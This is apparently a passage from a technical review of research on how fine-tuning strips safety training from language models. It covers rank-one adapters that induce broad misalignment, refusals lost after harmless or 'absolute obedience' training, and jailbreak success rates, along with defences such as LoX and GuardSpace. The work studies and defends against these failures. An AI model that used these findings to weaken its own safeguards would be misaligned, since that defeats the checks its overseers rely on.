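This is possible because a rank-one update restricts the change to a single output direction but doesn't limit how many inputs trigger that change. If most conversations have some component along the update's input direction, the update affects nearly all of them. A rank-one update can also be strong. Rao and colleagues used α = 256 with rank one, which gives a multiplier of 256, compared with 2 for their rank-32 adapters.

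A low-rank adapter may cause broader misalignment than a high-rank one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained adapters for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, broad misalignment fell almost to zero, while the model wrote more insecure code. The paper suggests that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill, so it strengthens a harmful tendency the model already has. However, smaller models didn't show this pattern, and Rao and colleagues produced broad misalignment even at rank 32.

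Rao and colleagues found no reliable sign in the adapter's weights that the model's alignment was changing, although Turner and co-authors had reported a sharp transition during training. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the adapter's direction turned abruptly at about step 200, but this didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later rounds of training had many such turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

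Fast recovery can depend on superficial features of the retraining data. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, only 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment largely avoids this problem by testing specific facts.

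Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of the misalignment on StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The adapter mainly changed how the model answered harmless questions.

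## Safety training and its loss in the spectrum of weight changes

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can undo some of this training, even if the new data is harmless. Researchers have looked for a safety subspace, a small set of weight directions that is responsible for refusals and could be left unchanged in later training. A few directions of the weight change from safety training can be enough to produce refusals, but useful skills seem to depend on the same directions. Of the defences with published scores here, the most successful instead keeps updates away from the input directions that harmful requests use.

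### Lost refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that users could get past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, measured the loss of safety training in Llama-2-7B. They first trained the model on 65,600 examples of human preferences between answers, until it complied with none of 100 harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data, having removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly. The model complied with 11% of the harmful requests after training on GSM8K, 32% after Alpaca and 52% after Dolly. These attack success rates count only answers that another language model gave the worst of five safety ratings.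 With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

One possible reason is overlap between inputs, since harmful requests share a language and a prompt format with ordinary instructions.

### How safety training changes the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combined an operation with some text to apply it to, and only certain combinations were unsafe. In English, for instance, "design a bicycle" is safe but "design a bomb" is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token and to keep answering safe prompts normally.

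The researchers computed the weight delta from safety training for the first feed-forward matrix in each of the last two layers. They measured how much of each output direction u of the delta lay in the left null space of W, the matrix's weights before safety training. This space contains the output directions that W can't produce, for which uᵀW = 0. In practice, they also included weak directions of W that together held no more than 1% of its energy.

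The delta's output directions lay mostly in the left null space of the original weights. The first feed-forward matrix in a GPT-style model usually has four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three quarters of its output dimensions are in the left null space. Even a random unit vector would have a component of about √0.75, or 0.87, there, so a large component is not surprising by itself. But updates from ordinary instruction tuning had much smaller components in that space, so safety training evidently added outputs that the old weights could hardly produce.

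Jain and colleagues also measured which inputs triggered the change. For an input vector a of length one, they computed

σᵢvᵢᵀa

for each of the delta's leading input directions vᵢ, where σᵢ is the singular value. The results were close to zero for safe prompts and larger for unsafe ones. Such an update barely changes the layer's outputs on safe prompts. The safe examples in the training data probably encouraged this selectivity.

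The model's internal representations of unsafe prompts also came to vary mainly along one direction. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe prompts. Multiplying the weight delta by a number between 0 and 1 changed how clearly the model separated safe and unsafe prompts. Multiplying it by more than 1 made models with weaker safety training more resistant to attack without harming their performance on safe prompts.

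This selectivity is also a weakness. Jain and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and found that success rates against one model ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%, depending on the kind of jailbreak. The successful prompts produced internal vectors similar to those of safe prompts, so the safety update had little effect on them.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-2 and Llama-3. But they compared the pretrained models with the released chat versions, which had also learned to follow instructions, so the weight differences aren't specific to safety. The artificial language gives cleaner evidence about what safety training does.

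### Safety training with LoRA

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning as ways to make chat models refuse more harmful requests. The safety data consisted of 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. Some of the fully fine-tuned models also trained on 12,000 general examples. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the accuracy on two general benchmarks, in percent:

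| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
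| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

LoRA made both models much safer with little loss of other abilities. For Qwen, it did better on all three measures than full fine-tuning on mixed data. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped more attacks, but Llama's MMLU score then fell to 9.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The low score probably reflects refusals more than lost knowledge, since Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless instructions.

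To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of ΔW and of the original matrix W₀, computed all 64 cosine similarities between the two sets, and recorded the largest. They report the matrices with the highest values, which were typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

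The measurement covers only the eight strongest input directions of W₀, so it supports a narrower claim. LoRA's random initialization may also contribute to the low similarity. Among 64 pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is usually about 0.04, so an adapter whose A matrix changes little would show low similarity whatever it learned.

The training data did make some difference, though, so the random start can't be the whole explanation. LoRA adapters trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples had higher similarities than the safety adapter and harmed general performance more.

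The size of the update can't explain LoRA's advantage either, because in most layers LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did. Yet it changed the models' internal vectors less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks. These changes in the vectors are better evidence of selectivity than the cosine similarities, because they show the effect on each kind of input directly.

These results are compatible with the evidence that new directions in LoRA models can cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues identified intruder dimensions by their output directions, while Mou and colleagues compared input directions. An update can add a new output direction that is active only for inputs that ordinary tasks rarely use.

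### Refusals from a few directions

Some evidence suggests that a small part of the weights is responsible for refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the SVD of a model's activations to identify low-rank parts of its weights related to safety. According to Perin and colleagues, removing these parts broke the model's safeguards without making it less useful.

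Perin and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in the weight delta from safety training, ΔW_align. They defined it as the space spanned by the k strongest output directions of the delta. If Uₖ contains these directions, the projection onto the subspace is

Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ

To choose k, they added PₖΔW_align to the base model and increased k until the model refused about as reliably as the fully trained one. In this test, six directions per matrix were enough for the Llama-2 model with the most safety training, and three were enough for the other models. A matrix in Llama-2-7B has thousands of directions. The test doesn't show whether the selected directions also affect other behaviour.

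### Measuring damage to the subspace

Perin and colleagues then measured what share of the weight change lay in the safety subspace before and after further fine-tuning:

R_align = ‖PₖΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖Pₖ(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

Here ΔW_ft is the weight update from the later fine-tuning. The paper compares four Llama-2 models with different amounts of safety training, each fine-tuned on GSM8K. With k = 10, the ratio R_ft/R_align was 0.39 for the model with the least safety training and 0.56 for the model with the most. The model with the highest ratio also lost the fewest refusals, and its attack success rate in this experiment was 15%. For the model with the lowest ratio, the paper gives attack success rates of 33%, 47% and 53% in different places.

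Perin and colleagues conclude from the lower ratio that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace, but the ratio can also fall because the later update makes the total change larger. For example, suppose ΔW_align has a norm of 1 and R_align is 0.4. If the later update has a norm of 2, is perpendicular to ΔW_align and lies entirely outside the subspace, the total norm is √5. R_ft is then 0.4/√5, or about 0.18, even though the safety component still has a norm of 0.4.

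The measured values are close to what this kind of dilution would produce. The last column of the table gives the values expected if the later update is 1.5 times as large as ΔW_align and points in random directions. The factor of 1.5 is fitted to the first row, and the other rows are calculated from that factor and the shapes of Llama-2-7B's matrices. The figures are for the model with the most safety training.

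| Directions in the subspace (k) | R_align | Measured R_ft | R_ft from dilution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.75 |

The same calculation fits the model with the least safety training if the later update is about 2.4 times as large as ΔW_align. More safety training probably produces a larger ΔW_align, so the ratio may mostly reflect the relative sizes of the two updates. These are averages over many matrices, so erosion in some of them could still matter. But the ratio by itself is weak evidence that later training removes what safety training added.

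### Strengthening the strongest directions

Perin and colleagues' method, also called LoX, makes the leading part of the safety update stronger before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W = W_base + ΔW_align + αPₖΔW_align

For the main Llama-2 model they used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which multiplies the six strongest pieces of the safety update by 2.25. The table gives attack success rates after later fine-tuning:

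| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 84% | 42% |

The model could still learn new tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and its helpfulness after Dolly training was 2.23 out of 5 with LoX and 2.07 without it.

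The protection was less reliable in other conditions. The 42% in the last row is the average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. In the Llama-2 model with the least safety training, LoX raised the success rate of the obedience attack from 69% to 81%. In Mistral-7B, it lowered the rate after Alpaca training by only three percentage points. It also gave no benefit on GSM8K at the highest learning rate tested.

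LoX also made the main model less helpful before any further training, lowering its helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79. Strengthening the whole safety update lowered the score further, to 1.60, with α = 1 and made the answers meaningless with α = 1.25. Perin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the weak directions. However, applying the same α to the whole update also changes the weights more, so the size of the change could explain some of the difference.

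The LoX paper mapped the attack success rate for weights around the model to see why the method works. The original model was near the edge of a region where it refused harmful requests, and later fine-tuning moved it out. LoX moved the model farther from the edge, so a similar change in weights left it inside. This explanation doesn't require later training to damage the safety subspace in particular.

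### Testing whether the directions are specific to safety

If a weight subspace affected only safety, developers could protect refusals by removing the part of each later update that lies in it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters. They built candidate subspaces from the strongest output directions of two kinds of weight delta. One was the difference between a base model and its released chat version, and the other was the change from fine-tuning the base model on safe responses.

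They then fine-tuned the chat and safety-tuned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in a candidate subspace. As controls, they used subspaces of the same size built from randomly chosen singular vectors of the safety delta or from a random matrix.

The candidate subspaces held no more of the updates' energy than the random ones, whether the training was useful or harmful. This agrees with the calculation that treats the later update in the LoX experiment as random relative to the safety subspace. Later updates therefore don't seem to concentrate in the strongest directions of the safety delta.

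Ponkshe and colleagues report that the parts of the weight change in the strongest directions had a larger effect than random parts with the same energy. These parts improved maths more after useful training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training. The researchers conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general.

Another experiment used a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Full training raised the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5 3B from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Versions that kept half the directions of the update scored 64% to 65% on maths and 1.57 to 1.69 on harmfulness, whichever method the researchers used to choose the directions. Removing the other half reduced harmfulness but also removed most of the improvement in maths.

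The researchers repeated the weight experiments for single layers and for a model with a different kind of safety training (DPO) and found no subspace that affected safety alone.

### Overlap between different updates

The strongest directions of the safety delta might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also measured how much the main output directions of different updates overlap. For each update, they kept enough directions to cover a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the directions from two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

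‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces in d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap was largest between useful and harmful training in the chat models, and between maths and safety training in the safety-tuned models. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that if safety had its own subspace, harmful training and safety training should overlap most, because both change how a model responds to harmful requests.

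Shared training conditions could explain some of the overlap between the useful and harmful updates in chat models. Both updates started from the same chat model and came from the same researchers' training procedure, while the model's developer had produced the earlier alignment update with different data.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar result when they compared activations for maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. The researchers conclude that safe and harmful behaviour are not linearly separable.

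That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Suppose every harmful prompt produces a value near 1 along some axis and every safe prompt produces a value near −1. The two groups use the same axis, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a threshold at zero separates them. Jain and colleagues compared the positions of the two groups and found separate clusters. The overlap test shows that harmful and useful prompts share dimensions, but it doesn't rule out a linear rule that distinguishes them.

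### How the two results fit together

LoX and the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues test different properties of safety subspaces, although their results seem to disagree. In LoX, Perin and colleagues show that a few directions are sufficient for refusals and that strengthening them helps refusals survive later training. Ponkshe and colleagues show that those directions also matter for other skills.

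For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request if the layer's output along a direction u exceeds 1. Safety training raises the output to 1.2, and later maths training lowers it to 0.8, so the model complies. If developers first strengthen the safety update so that the output is 2.0, the same maths training lowers it to 1.6 and the model still refuses. But if the maths skill also uses u, blocking every later change along u would protect refusals but hinder maths training. The loss of helpfulness that LoX causes before any further training is consistent with safety and other skills sharing directions in this way.

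Both studies define their weight subspaces by output directions. Jain and colleagues found the clearest difference between safe and unsafe prompts in the input directions of the safety update. Suppose maths training adds two pieces to the weights:

ΔW = s₁uv₁ᵀ + s₂uv₂ᵀ

Here harmful prompts lie along v₁ and maths problems lie along the perpendicular direction v₂. Removing the output direction u deletes both parts of the weight change, while removing the input direction v₁ deletes only the part that affects harmful prompts. Safety and maths can therefore share every output direction and still be separable by their inputs. Real prompts overlap more than this, so experiments are needed to find out how much safety can be protected without harming the new skill.

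### Keeping updates away from harmful inputs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, applied this kind of input protection to LoRA. Their method, GuardSpace, runs several hundred harmful prompts through the model and records each layer's input vectors X. The adapter is BAP, where P projects onto the null space of C = XXᵀ. As in Wang and colleagues' method for image classifiers, training can then change the weights without changing the layer's response to the sampled inputs. GuardSpace requires an exact null space, but a practical version may need to treat singular values below a small cutoff as zero, as Wang and colleagues did.

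GuardSpace also changes the adapter's starting point. It computes the SVD of WC, which emphasizes the parts of W that respond most to harmful prompts, and starts the adapter from the 128 weakest components.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using GSM8K data that apparently included 10% harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

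| Starting point | Projection | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Weakest components | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Weakest components | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provided nearly all the protection against safety loss, and accuracy didn't fall. The new starting point mostly affected accuracy. The model can therefore learn the maths task without changing how its layers respond to most harmful prompts.

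Zhang and colleagues also compared GuardSpace with two other defences. Safe LoRA projects updates onto a subspace derived from the difference between the base and aligned models, much like the ones Ponkshe and colleagues tested. AsFT uses a penalty to discourage updates in harmful directions. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by the GSM8K accuracy, in percent:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
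|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4 / 13.8 | 4.8 / 49.0 | 2.0 / 77.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 / 23.8 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 50.0 / 69.8 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 / 23.6 | 10.4 / 50.4 | 6.0 / 77.0 |
| AsFT | 14.4 / 26.0 | 7.2 / 63.4 | 4.8 / 74.2 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 / 28.0 | 3.2 / 65.4 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

On Qwen, Safe LoRA removed most of the added harmfulness but also nearly all of the improvement in maths, as expected from Ponkshe and colleagues' results. Task performance doesn't always fall so much. On Llama fine-tuned to classify news articles, Safe LoRA reduced the harmful score from 17.6% to 5.6% and lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 81.2%.

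Fine-tuning reduced Gemma's maths accuracy, and GuardSpace prevented almost none of this loss. This fits GuardSpace's design, because its projector preserves the layers' responses only to inputs that resemble harmful prompts.

The harmful examples in the training data explain much of the damage in these experiments. When the GSM8K data for Llama contained no harmful examples, ordinary LoRA raised the harmful score only from 2.4% to 8.8%. With 20% harmful examples, the score rose to 60.0%, while GuardSpace kept it at 2.4% with nearly the same maths accuracy. GuardSpace probably works here by making compliant answers to harmful requests hard to learn.

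Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their projector with a random one that removes the same number of input directions, so some of the protection could come from restricting the update in general. However, the harmful score fell from 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts to around 4% to 6% with more than 220, which suggests that the projector works by covering the inputs that harmful requests use.

### Protecting activations as well

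Peng and colleagues also project updates away from harmful inputs, but they allow directions in which those inputs have little or no component. They cite Ponkshe and colleagues' results as a reason not to rely on weight constraints alone. They also penalize activation changes, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few active features.

Peng and colleagues train the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refuses. During fine-tuning, they run a batch of harmful prompts alongside each batch of task data and penalize changes in the features linked to refusals. They report that this combination had the lowest harmful scores among the defences they compared on four models, with little effect on accuracy.

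The GuardSpace results suggest that weight projection alone can be enough when it covers every adapted layer, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' proof. Peng and colleagues project only some of the matrices, so their method depends more on its penalty on activations.

Both methods depend on which harmful prompts the developers sample. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, successful jailbreaks produced internal vectors similar to those of safe prompts. A projector built from plainly harmful requests may not cover those vectors, so later training could still change how the model responds to jailbreaks. Adding jailbreaks to the sample would also protect more of the directions that ordinary tasks use, leaving fewer directions for later training to change.
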